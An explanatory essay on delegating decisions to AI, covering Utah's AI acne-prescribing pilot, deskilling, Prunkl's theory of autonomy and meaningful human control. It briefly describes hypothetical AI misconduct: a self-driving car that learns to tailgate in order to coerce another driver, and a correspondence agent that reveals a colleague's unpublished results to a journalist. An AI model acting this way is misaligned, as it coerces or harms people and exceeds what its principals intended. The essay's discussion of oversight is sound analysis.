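# Delegating Decisions to AI: Human Autonomy, Meaningful Control and the Loss of Competence

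## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI system?

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system make the decision, or prepare it so fully that a person only approves it. Banks do this with loan applications, hospitals with scans, and many drivers with their routes. Much of the debate concerns how accurate and fair the systems are. A separate concern is that people who regularly leave one kind of decision to a system may lose the skill to make it, to notice the system's errors and to take over when it fails. The philosopher Carina Prunkl counts this loss of competence among the risks that AI poses to human autonomy, a person's effective capacity to act on their own beliefs, values and reasons.

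A pilot program in Utah shows what delegating a decision to an AI system can look like. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began treating adults there for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that it was the first pilot of its kind. Patients verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Ten to fifteen minutes later, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The system can select only from preapproved treatments, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All are drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The app blocks minors, pregnant patients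 and people with severe acne, or passes them to a human clinician.

Utah ordinarily requires a licence to practise medicine, but a state office relaxed the rules for this one product for twelve months, on condition that physicians supervise it. The supervision loosens in stages, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's own announcement describe in nearly the same way. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it goes out. For up to 500 patients after that, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. From then on, physicians check a sample of at least 10% each month, plus every case involving a side effect. Press accounts differ on the intervals; ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews followed by a weekly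 sample. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The pilot is an example of delegation, but it is not evidence that anyone has lost a skill. It is new and covers one low-risk condition. The company must report agreement rates, escalations and complaints, none of which measures what the physicians could do without the system.

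### How far the delegation goes

Delegation comes in degrees, and the Utah stages sit close to three of them.

A system is advisory when nothing happens until a person decides. Formally, Nolla's system is advisory for the first 100 patients. But some advice leaves less for the person to do. A reference book that lists suitable creams leaves the physician to question the patient, examine the skin and choose, whereas Nolla's system delivers a finished prescription that needs only approval. The physicians therefore practise judging whether a treatment suits the patient's face and medical history. They get much less practice at choosing a treatment themselves, and none at drawing out facts a patient forgot to mention, because a questionnaire has replaced the conversation. These skills overlap, but a physician can be good at judging treatments without being good at choosing them.

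A system decides unless overruled when its choice takes effect by default and a person can reverse it. A strict version would hold each prescription for a day so that a physician could stop it. The Utah version is looser because the prescription goes out first, and the physician may not see it for a week. Physicians at this stage still look at every case, so they still practise recognising acne and judging treatments across the full range of patients the app accepts. But they no longer have to commit to a decision, because no patient is waiting for their answer and the prescription stands if they do nothing. For a skin cream the delay probably does little harm, and the company chose acne partly because the condition is, as it has said publicly, "well understood, low risk".

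When physicians review only a small sample of a system's decisions, the system makes most of them alone. This review can miss most errors. Suppose the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong. A random 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, and in roughly one month out of three it would contain none. Physicians would catch some of the rest because they see every reported side effect, though a cream that merely fails to work may produce no report. The physicians also get less practice, because they now judge 100 routine cases instead of 1,000, and the work is closer to quality control than to treating patients.

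Clinicians also receive the cases that the system passes on. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients who do not improve "get bumped up to one of our clinicians", as do decisions about any drug that does not go on the skin. Clinicians therefore see a smaller share of ordinary cases and a larger share of awkward ones. Fadul sees this as the purpose of the pilot, because a dermatologist with fewer basic acne cases has more time for melanoma. This is a fair argument, since delegation can shift practice to where it is worth more. The worry is that ordinary cases may teach something that awkward ones do not, starting with what an ordinary case looks like, and that trainees need them most.

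How much of a decision is handed over depends on which part the system takes, as well as on how much people check its work. In Utah's separate pilots for refills, an AI system may renew only what a physician has already ordered, and any new drug or changed dose needs a physician. In the later phase of those pilots, the system can send a refill to the pharmacist without a physician reviewing it first, but a physician has still judged that the patient needs the drug. Nolla's system assesses the patient, grades the acne and picks the treatment. Even with two physicians approving every prescription, it arguably takes over more of the thinking than a refill system running on its own.

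### The basic terms

The operator is the person who uses or supervises an AI system and has to answer for the decision. In the Utah pilot, this is the physician, not the patient. Every prescription is issued under the licence of a physician, the prescriber of record, even at the sampling stage, when the physician may never have seen the case. The pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

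Competence is the knowledge, skill and judgement that a person needs to make a given kind of decision well without the system. For acne, it includes telling acne from similar rashes, grading its severity, and knowing which patients should not use which drugs. Competence is specific to each kind of decision, so a dermatologist can lose it for acne while keeping it for melanoma.

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. For example, a dermatologist might grade acne by eye every day for ten years, spend the next three years auditing samples, and then hesitate between moderate and severe.

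Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because an AI system did the work that would have taught it. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) relay the case of a second-year resident whose AI-written note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. This fits never-skilling, although the resident may have been able to do the reasoning and skipped it that day. The distinction from deskilling matters in practice because a deskilled physician has a skill to refresh and may remember having been better, whereas someone who never learned has neither advantage. Tsim and colleagues add mis-skilling, which means learning a flawed skill that passes for a sound one, as when a trainee picks up a system's mistakes along with what it does well.

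They also argue that these failures depend on the person and the task, which policies for a whole year-group of students overlook. A physician who has written a thousand discharge summaries loses little by having a system draft the next one. A first-year resident who submits such a draft without scrutiny may lose the practice that would have taught them to write and check one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. For example, a physician working through a long queue of prescriptions might approve a system's treatment plan for mild acne even though the patient's photograph shows deep, painful nodules. The same physician would have noticed the nodules if the photograph had arrived without the plan.

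Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the AI system. One could measure it by giving physicians the photographs and questionnaires without the recommendation and counting how often they choose a suitable treatment. A physician who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, regardless of how much they know about skin conditions. Performance with the system can therefore rise while unaided performance falls, and anyone who measures only performance with the system will miss the decline.

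### Skill, attention, and the power to object

Lost skill is one of three possible explanations for a reviewer letting a bad prescription through, and people often confuse the three.

Three physicians might each let the prescription for the patient with the nodules stand for a different reason. Dr Adams studies the photograph carefully but lacks the skill to recognise what it shows. Dr Brown would recognise it with proper attention but is skimming because the last eighty cases were fine. Dr Clark sees the mistake but can do little about it, for lack of authority or time. The patient may already have been using the cream for six days, or the employer may allow forty seconds per case and require a written justification for every objection but none for an approval.

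The outcome for the patient is the same whichever physician missed the error, so a record of missed errors is not enough to identify what went wrong. It helps to retest each physician on the same case, with plenty of time and without the recommendation. Adams will still fail, but Brown and Clark will get it right, so a refresher course would not help them. Brown needs work arranged to sustain attention, perhaps with shorter sessions or a requirement to record a view before seeing the system's, while Clark needs different rules.

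The losses can also reinforce one another. A physician who has no real power to object has less reason to look closely, and one who does not look closely gets little practice. The losses probably happen at different speeds, since an employer can remove the authority to object in an afternoon by changing a policy, while a well-established skill presumably takes much longer to fade.

In Utah's prescribing pilots, the timing of physicians' objections changes first. From the first day that physicians review cases only afterwards, even the most skilled and attentive of them cannot stop a prescription before it reaches the patient. They lose this control long before any of their skills could have faded. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that the state's medical board has raised concerns about how physicians supervise the pilots, and describes the board as well placed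 to point out where oversight is weak.

### Why the safeguard may weaken

Physicians are the safeguard in the Utah arrangement. They approve prescriptions, audit samples and take the difficult cases, and their rate of agreement with the system helps determine when supervision can loosen. This all depends on their ability to tell a good prescription from a bad one, but the better the system performs, the fewer chances they have to use that ability on ordinary patients. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same difficulty in industrial plants and called it one of the ironies of automation.

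Nolla states that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, a physician reviewing 100 prescriptions would object to about four. A good system would produce high agreement, but so would inattentive reviewers, and the percentage alone doesn't show which is the cause. If automation bias set in among the reviewers, the figure would rise and the company could more easily qualify for lighter supervision. Utah's use of two physicians at the outset protects against this, since two people working separately are less likely to miss the same error, but it protects less if both start from the same recommendation.

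The difficulty is sharper under the fallback rule, which requires the system to stop prescribing on its own and physicians to review every case again after a severe adverse event or a critical failure. The rule is sensible and hard to improve on, but it would return the full load to physicians just when the system has proved unreliable. By then, there may be many more patients than the original 100, and the physicians may have spent months reviewing only one routine case in ten. For acne, over a single year, they would probably manage well enough. The worry is stronger where the decision is harder and the system has run for years without trouble, because the people who step in would face a more difficult task with less recent practice.

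## How does Prunkl explain autonomy, and where does competence fit?

A physician who can no longer judge prescriptions is a danger to patients. Prunkl's account adds a concern for the physician's own autonomy.

Prunkl's account began as an attempt to clarify AI policy. Many guidelines promise to protect human autonomy, but Prunkl argued in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022) that they use the term in different ways. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wants no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". The OECD promotes a "capacity for human determination". Other groups want people to control and understand AI systems, or to keep the power to decide. The Association for Computing Machinery mentions autonomy in its code of ethics without defining it. These aims call for different measures. For example, a ban on manipulating voters online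 would not help a passenger who wants to take control of a driverless car.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, also puts loss of autonomy and loss of competence in a single category, "loss of human agency and autonomy". The category covers people delegating key decisions, AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, and people ending up disempowered, unable to shape their lives or "cognitively enfeebled". One expert suspected that the loss would happen because nobody could keep track of millions of interacting AI agents, which could occur even if every individual kept all their skills.

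### Authenticity and agency

Prunkl divides autonomy into two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and values are their own, not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency requires that the person can act on those beliefs and values and has meaningful options in matters that are important in their life. A voter deceived by a targeted advert can still vote freely, but the choice is less authentic. A patient denied treatment by a biased algorithm knows what they want but lacks the agency to get it.

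This explains much of the disagreement among the guidelines. The European expert group was protecting authenticity with its rule against manipulation, while the groups that want people to keep control over decisions were protecting agency. Prunkl lists three risks to authenticity and four to agency.

| Side of autonomy | Risk | Prunkl's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Manipulation | Recommendation systems that find and exploit weaknesses in how people decide |
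| Authenticity | Adaptive preference formation: people come to want whatever is on offer | Algorithms that preselect what people see online |
| Authenticity | Deception and adaptive belief formation | Social media algorithms that amplify conspiracy theories |
| Agency | Loss of opportunities | Racially biased algorithms that keep people from health care |
| Agency | Loss of freedom | Military drones and large-scale surveillance |
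| Agency | Loss of competence | Routine outsourcing of social, medical or financial decisions |
| Agency | Paternalism: overriding people's will for their own good | Health apps |

Prunkl gives loss of competence one sentence, which says it might occur if people routinely outsource more and more tasks to AI systems, including social, medical and financial decisions. She cites no study, describes no case and does not explain how outsourcing a task would erode the ability to do it. The piece is a short comment that treats all seven risks briefly, but it gives references for most of the other six. Her sentence is a plausible hypothesis, and citing it as proof that AI erodes skill would credit her with something she did not try to show.

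### Inside and outside the person

Prunkl developed the scheme in a longer 2024 paper, *Human Autonomy at Risk*. She calls authenticity the internal dimension of autonomy and agency the external one, and divides each into conditions that a person or their surroundings must meet.

On the internal side, competency conditions are the mental capacities needed for self-government, such as minimal rational thought, self-reflection, self-control, adequate information and freedom from self-deception. Authenticity conditions determine when a motive is truly the person's own. For the external side, Prunkl draws on the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie's chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). Freedom conditions are liberties, such as the freedom to practise a religion or express a political view. Opportunity conditions concern whether people have real access to worthwhile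 options, which depends heavily on law, politics and the economy. Prunkl concedes that the risks AI poses to the external side are not yet well defined.

She also distinguishes between AI systems as tools and as agents, which find their own means to a goal. Her example of a tool is the algorithm in a Facebook experiment, which researchers used to show people mostly cheerful or mostly gloomy posts from their friends. The users' own posts shifted to match. The researchers had decided in advance what to show, and the algorithm let them do it on a large scale.

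In her hypothetical example of an agent, two self-driving cars are travelling along a narrow lane. Adam, in the front car, is nervous and keeps braking, which holds up Beatrix behind him. But when Beatrix's car is very close, Adam is too afraid of a collision to brake. Beatrix's car, whose goal is to arrive safely and as fast as possible, might learn to drive right behind Adam to stop him braking, although nobody programmed it to coerce him.

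Many systems are part tool and part agent. YouTube wanted its algorithm to recommend relevant videos. It measured relevance by time spent on the platform, and the algorithm led people to ever more extreme material. Prunkl wants limits on how people may use AI tools, and also more work on technical safety for systems that act as agents.

Loss of competence does not fit easily into this part of her scheme. A reliable diagnostic system that everyone uses as intended could cause it, without a manipulator or any surprising behaviour by the system, so rules against misuse and tests for unwanted behaviour might both miss it.

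### Which side does a lost skill belong to?

In 2022 Prunkl put the loss of competence under agency, the external side of autonomy. In 2024 she put competency conditions on the internal side, and she does not comment on the difference. Competency conditions are general mental capacities, whereas the competence that people may lose by delegating is skill at one kind of decision. That explains part of the difference, but neither placement quite fits.

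Suppose Dr Davis has spent ten years approving diagnoses from a system that is nearly always right, and can no longer diagnose without it. She reasons clearly, controls her impulses, knows what she values and doesn't deceive herself, so she meets nearly all of Prunkl's competency conditions. She is also well informed in the ordinary sense, because the system usually gives her the right answer, though one could argue that she lacks adequate information because she can't work out for herself what a patient's symptoms mean. Her loss of skill therefore makes little difference to the internal side of autonomy as Prunkl describes it.

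The external side of autonomy accounts for this case better. Dr Davis might want to work in a remote clinic that has no such system, or to overrule a diagnosis that seems odd, but she can do neither. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Mackenzie follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in noting that some options are open only to people who have developed the relevant skills. This is a reason to count Dr Davis's situation as a lost opportunity. The law may allow her to practise in the remote clinic, but without the skill she does not really have that option.

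Yet Prunkl describes freedom and opportunity conditions as external to the individual, and Dr Davis would have the same difficulty at any hospital. By contrast, Dr Clark, the reviewer whose employer allows forty seconds per case, could object to bad prescriptions the same afternoon if the employer changed the rule. A new rule would not by itself restore Dr Davis's skill, though one that set aside time for practice might help her recover it.

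Losing a skill is most sensibly read as an internal change that reduces a person's external options. Mackenzie allows for this, since she treats the sides of autonomy as distinct but causally dependent on one another, and she places competence on the internal side. Prunkl's 2022 placement of competence then describes the harm, which is the loss of options, and the 2024 placement points to what has to be repaired, which is the person's skill.

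### Does delegating a decision give autonomy away?

*Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?* argues that more autonomy for machines need not mean less for people, because the word has two meanings. Engineers who call a system "autonomous" mean that it runs without human control, while a person's autonomy involves forming values and acting on them. Prunkl thinks some authors confuse the two when they write as though autonomy could pass from people to machines. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, for example, warn that the growth of "artificial autonomy" may undermine human autonomy, and Bayouth and colleagues wrote in 1997 of a possible transfer. On Prunkl's account, if Dr Davis has lost some autonomy by letting the system decide, it does not follow that the system has gained what she lost.

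Prunkl then examines both sides of human autonomy. A system can feed people manipulative content, or it can help a clinician overcome a bias. The effect on authenticity depends on the system's design and use, and whether it runs unsupervised does not by itself determine that effect.

Prunkl illustrates agency with an example that doesn't involve AI. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. She asked him voluntarily and doesn't have to eat what he buys. Prunkl concludes that Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy. Delegation is compatible with autonomy as long as it is voluntary and rests on informed consent. Prunkl thinks the same applies to delegating to an AI system.

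Prunkl then considers a harder version of the case, in which Sarah had no time to shop and no real choice about asking. She answers that dependence is not a problem in itself, since everyone depends on electricity and on other people. She thinks the dependence must be legitimate and morally defensible, but she does not explain how to tell whether it is.

The argument is convincing for a single act of delegation. But unlike Sarah, who can do her own shopping next week, Dr Davis cannot simply go back to making her own diagnoses. Each of her thousands of approvals might pass Prunkl's test, even if together they leave her unable to stop relying on the system. Her consent is also weaker than Sarah's, because a hospital may have chosen the system, and a doctor starting to use it may not know what ten years of use could do to her skill.

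In a footnote, Prunkl mentions a proposal by Floridi and Cowls that humans should choose which decisions to delegate and be able to reverse the choice. She points out that "humans" could mean users, operators or citizens, with very different results. In Dr Davis's case, the hospital can reverse the choice by switching the system off, but she can reverse it only if she has kept the skill. Prunkl's conclusion that there is no inherent trade-off can still hold, because she accepts that AI systems sometimes harm autonomy and denies only that they do so simply because they run independently.

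### Would she accept it on reflection?

Dr Davis may not mind any of this. Prunkl uses the philosopher John Christman's test of authenticity, under which a decision or desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. The reflection is hypothetical, so nobody has to examine every value they hold. It must take account of the person's history and situation and be free from distorting influences. The person doesn't have to approve of the decision or desire, because people can accept a trait as their own without being proud of it.

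Prunkl concludes from the test that watching what users do cannot establish whether a system manipulates them. Someone has to give them a chance to reflect and then find out whether they endorse their decisions.

If Dr Davis reflects on her reliance and decides she would rather spend her time talking to patients than puzzling over symptoms, the reliance is authentically hers. But she still cannot diagnose, so the authenticity of her reliance does not improve her agency. This is a good reason to treat the two separately.

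The test works less well on a single diagnosis. Suppose the system identifies a rash as eczema and Dr Davis signs. If someone asked her to reflect, she would probably feel no alienation, because she has no view of her own that conflicts with the diagnosis. She would endorse a wrong diagnosis as sincerely as a right one. Asking users whether they stand by their decisions, as Prunkl recommends, would therefore reveal little about people who have already lost their competence.

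In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), Christman reports that philosophers have a related objection to tests of this kind. Manipulation or oppression may have shaped a person's reflective judgements as much as their desires, and checking those judgements would take further judgements, without end. The usual reply is to add conditions on the reflection, for instance that nothing distorts it. One could also require the person to be competent in the field, which would deal with Dr Davis's case. But this would also rule out a patient who knows no medicine and sensibly trusts a doctor, so the condition seems too strong for people in general. It is more reasonable for someone whose job is to check the decision.

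### Confidence in one's own judgement

Some doctors might keep the skill but stop trusting it. Prunkl's two sides of autonomy do not quite capture this loss of self-trust, but Mackenzie's account has a third. Prunkl's external side is close to Mackenzie's self-determination, and the internal side is close to her self-governance. Mackenzie's third is self-authorisation, which means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life and to settle one's own reasons. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, she writes that this requires people to see themselves as answerable to others for their reasons, to have suitable self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, and to be recognised by others as autonomous.

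Mackenzie was writing about oppression, and her example is an employee who faces constant racist and sexist abuse from her boss and co-workers and struggles to keep her self-regard. Prunkl connects the idea to AI only briefly, suggesting that a "computer knows best" attitude could affect accountability. The idea extends naturally to delegation. Suppose Dr Evans diagnoses as well as ever, but her colleagues look sceptical whenever she overrules the system. After a year of this she stops overruling it, even when she is right. No rule prevents her from doing so, but she trusts herself less, and her colleagues are less willing to recognise her as someone whose judgement counts.

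Lower confidence isn't always harmful, however. Mackenzie requires only that people have appropriate attitudes towards themselves, and she treats all of these conditions as matters of degree. Dr Evans has too little confidence, whereas Dr Davis is right to doubt her unaided diagnoses. Encouraging Dr Davis to trust herself more without restoring her skill would put her patients at risk.

Dr Davis has more trouble with the first condition. For Mackenzie, being answerable means being prepared to give reasons and to defend or revise them when others question them. If a patient asks why she ruled out an infection, Dr Davis can reply that the system is usually right. That is a decent reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain what about this patient's rash rules out an infection.

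### Autonomy within one field of skill

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill, rather than autonomy across a person's whole life. It covers people who make decisions with the help of AI, such as doctors and judges, and leaves aside the people those decisions affect.

This partly explains where competence belongs. Across Dr Davis's whole life, the ability to diagnose is one option among many, and she remains an autonomous adult if she loses it. Within medicine, that ability is part of governing her own decisions, so it works like a competency condition there. She can therefore lose autonomy as a diagnostician and keep it everywhere else. The authors accept that the narrower scope also includes losses that may be harmless, such as a programmer losing the ability to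 code unaided.

They describe three ways AI can reduce autonomy within a field. It can weaken competence at the moment of use, weaken it over time, or shift a person's values without their noticing.

The first can happen to someone who has lost no skill. People who use a familiar tool don't think about it until something goes wrong. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist running an MRI scanner can see when a patient has failed to hold their breath, and can pause the scan. The paper argues that AI systems usually give no such warning. Image-recognition systems can mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas, and small changes to an image can make a system give a wildly wrong answer with high stated confidence. The operator knows the system's overall accuracy but has little idea whether it is wrong in a particular case. This impairs metacognition, a person's sense of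 how well they are thinking and when to doubt themselves or a tool.

The point is a good one, but it concerns skill at using the system, whereas Dr Davis has lost the skill of working without it. The two skills interact, because an expert can sometimes catch an error without any warning signal when the answer looks wrong. The argument is therefore strongest where the operator cannot check the output independently, which is more often the case for people who have lost their unaided skill.

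Buijsman and colleagues examine the loss of competence over time, which Prunkl mentioned in a sentence, and divide it into two kinds. In cognitive deskilling, people become less able to find and use the information a decision needs, as Dr Davis does. In metacognitive deskilling, they lose confidence in the judgements they make without AI, as Dr Evans does. Buijsman and colleagues expect the two to compound each other, because someone who knows less and trusts themselves less will reject fewer of the system's suggestions, including those they ought to reject. They also count failure to acquire a skill as deskilling. Unlike Prunkl, they cite studies, including interviews in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers' data as they relied more on AI. These self-reports are weaker evidence than tests of unaided performance.

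The last of the three concerns authenticity. Following Christman and others, the authors hold that a person's values can change authentically, but they add that the person must at least be able, in principle, to become aware of the change. Otherwise the person cannot judge whether it fits with who they are. Their main evidence is a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. Their posts tended to follow the assistant's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

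The experiment measured opinions shortly after a single session. The authors only conjecture that such shifts last, or add up over years into a change of values. Another of their examples fits the heading less well. In a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system continued to make more errors in the direction of its bias after the system was gone. This is closer to mis-skilling, because they had learned a mistake about images and nothing suggests that their values had changed.

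Buijsman and colleagues consider changed values more worrying than lost competence, because changes in values are harder to detect and undo. They suggest that competence can be restored, sometimes just by removing the AI system. That might be enough for Dr Evans, who still has her skill and would have to use it. But Dr Davis would be unable to diagnose her patient without the system.

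## What makes human control over an AI system meaningful?

Human control over an AI system is "meaningful" when it is real enough for people to fairly bear responsibility for what the system does. The idea comes from a debate about weapons. Dr Davis still has formal control, since she signs every diagnosis and can reject any of them. But she can no longer tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one, so her signature probably doesn't protect anyone.

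### From weapons to a general theory

*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso et al., 2024) credits the British organisation Article 36 with making the phrase "meaningful human control" prominent from 2013. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over each attack by autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. In 2016 Roff and Moyes explained that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have meaningful control. Many governments welcomed the phrase because it was easy to understand and, unlike a ban, left room for weapons with some independent functions. However, it was unclear what meaningful control required.

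*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its theory of control on an account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza of when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. On that account, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail this requirement by seeing good reason to go out and help a stranger but being unable to do it. The process must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing. It can include a coin toss, because someone who knowingly decides that way has adopted the method and cannot shift responsibility to the coin. The paper extends this account to machines by treating an AI system as part of the process through which people act. The two requirements then become conditions, called tracking and tracing, on the system and the people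 around it.

### Tracking and tracing

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack a building that enemy fighters are using, but wants it to turn back if children are inside. The drone must detect any children inside and turn back if it does, and it must not report children when there are none.

A good record does not prove that a system responds to the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very reliably by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone could attack fifty buildings without harming a child only because none of them had children inside.

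Tracking does not guarantee good behaviour either. A commander might know that the drone cannot tell children from fighters and send it anyway to gain an advantage. The drone would then be tracking the commander's reasons, so the attack would be under human control, but it would still be a crime.

Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink.

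Suppose the drone often fails to detect children at dusk. The programmers know this but assume that the commander will decide when to use it. The commander accepts responsibility but has had too little training and thinks the drone works equally well at any hour. Tracing fails because no single person has both the knowledge and the responsibility it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a problem of safety as well as blame, because tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

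### Where competence comes in

Tracing depends on competence, although competence is not named in either condition. Suppose that when Dr Davis's hospital bought its diagnostic system, two senior dermatologists tested it and found that it often mistook fungal infections for eczema in patients who had already used steroid creams. They told their colleagues to examine those patients themselves. Ten years later, both dermatologists have retired, and the remaining doctors have approved the system's diagnoses for so long that none of them would spot the mistake. The software and the rules are the same, and a doctor still signs the form, but tracing fails because nobody now understands where the system goes wrong.

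The dermatologists' report leaves the doctors "in a position to understand" only if someone reads it and can recognise the patients it describes. If having the report on file were enough, almost any hospital would meet the standard. Laboratory tests could partly replace the skill of recognising these patients, since a skin scraping can reveal a fungus to a doctor who is poor at identifying rashes. A hospital that tested enough patients could therefore keep track of the system's errors without keeping all of its old diagnostic skill.

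Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn against assuming that people understand a system because the rules require them to. They draw on a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. Few generals could judge all of this without training.

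### Must the operator be the person who understands?

Tracing requires one person who understands the system, and that person need not be the operator. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the account the same way, stating that control is meaningful as long as some of the people involved meet the two conditions. An engineer at the company that built the diagnostic system might therefore satisfy tracing for the whole hospital, even if Dr Davis knows very little about rashes.

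There are good reasons to allow control to be shared with people other than the operator. A pilot relies on designers, inspectors and mechanics and could not repeat all their checks. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) includes vehicle designers, regulators and society at large among those who can exert control over an automated car.

But an engineer who understands the system is rarely there when it makes a mistake. The engineer can prevent foreseen errors, for instance by having the system refuse patients who have used steroid creams. When an unforeseen error reaches Dr Davis, only she is in a position to stop it.

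Control in advance may be the main practical way to oversee some AI agents that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the time she hoped to save. If she only reviewed general patterns, she might learn too late that the agent had mentioned a colleague's unpublished results to a journalist. They propose that, before the agent starts, she set out rules, values and conditions for referring a message back to her, and that she later inspect its records and revise the rules. She still needs the competence to tell which messages are delicate, which she probably gained by answering them herself.

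Dr Davis may also be blamed unfairly. If only the engineer understands the system, then the engineer or the company should answer for its errors, but Dr Davis's name is on the diagnosis. The account also does not address her loss of autonomy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to secure responsibility, and someone else's understanding of the system can do that. But that understanding cannot give Dr Davis back the option of practising without the system, which is part of what Prunkl calls agency.

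The objection is therefore right about tracing, but the operator's competence still matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that designers must ensure that people along the chain can do their tasks. Dr Davis needs the skill to catch errors if the hospital relies on her to catch them. If it relies on the laboratory and the engineer instead, she may not need that skill, but then the hospital should stop presenting her signature as a safeguard.

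### Whose reasons should the system follow?

People can be wrong about what they have reason to do, which complicates the requirement that a system track human reasons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that move someone to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. A doctor who mistakes a fungal infection for eczema has a motivating reason to prescribe a steroid cream but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. A system that followed the doctor's mistaken belief would help her harm the patient.

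On this reading, a system could track the right reasons even if its operator knew nothing about medicine. But someone would have to establish that it did, and that person would need to know what counts as a good reason to choose one treatment for a rash over another.

Veluwenkamp also questions whether tracking can show who is responsible. Some authors hold that the people whose reasons a system tracks are responsible for what it does. But according to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons. The patient's infection is then a reason for Dr Davis, the engineer and the hospital manager alike, so the system's response to it doesn't show which of them is responsible. The solution Veluwenkamp finds most plausible is to let tracing alone determine responsibility. This makes the loss of understanding more serious, because tracing, unlike tracking,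 depends on understanding.

### What control requires in practice

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into a design. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore proposed four properties that engineers can work towards, with automated cars and automated hiring as their examples:

- **Explicit limits.** Designers state where the system can work and where it ought to. Software may be able to score a job applicant's facial expressions, but it does not follow that an employer should use it for that.
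- **Compatible pictures of the task.** The people and the system need matching representations of the situation and of each other's limits. It is dangerous if the driver acts as though the car has control while the car's software assigns control to the driver.
- **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and have authority only over what they are able to do.
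- **Links to human decisions.** People should know they are responsible when they make a decision that shapes the system's behaviour, and records should allow others to work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

Competence matters most to whether a person's ability matches their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count skill, tools and time as parts of ability. A car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves the driver with authority but no time to use it. They add that a driver who seldom drives may lose the skill to take over, and that a manager who only approves a system's hiring recommendations may end up in a similar position.

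*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that write software. It warns that when people lack the authority, access, tools or time to intervene, responsibility goes to whoever was closest rather than whoever had control. One remedy it gives is to move responsibility to the role that already has control. If Dr Davis's hospital does not restore her skill, it should therefore stop making her responsible for catching errors.

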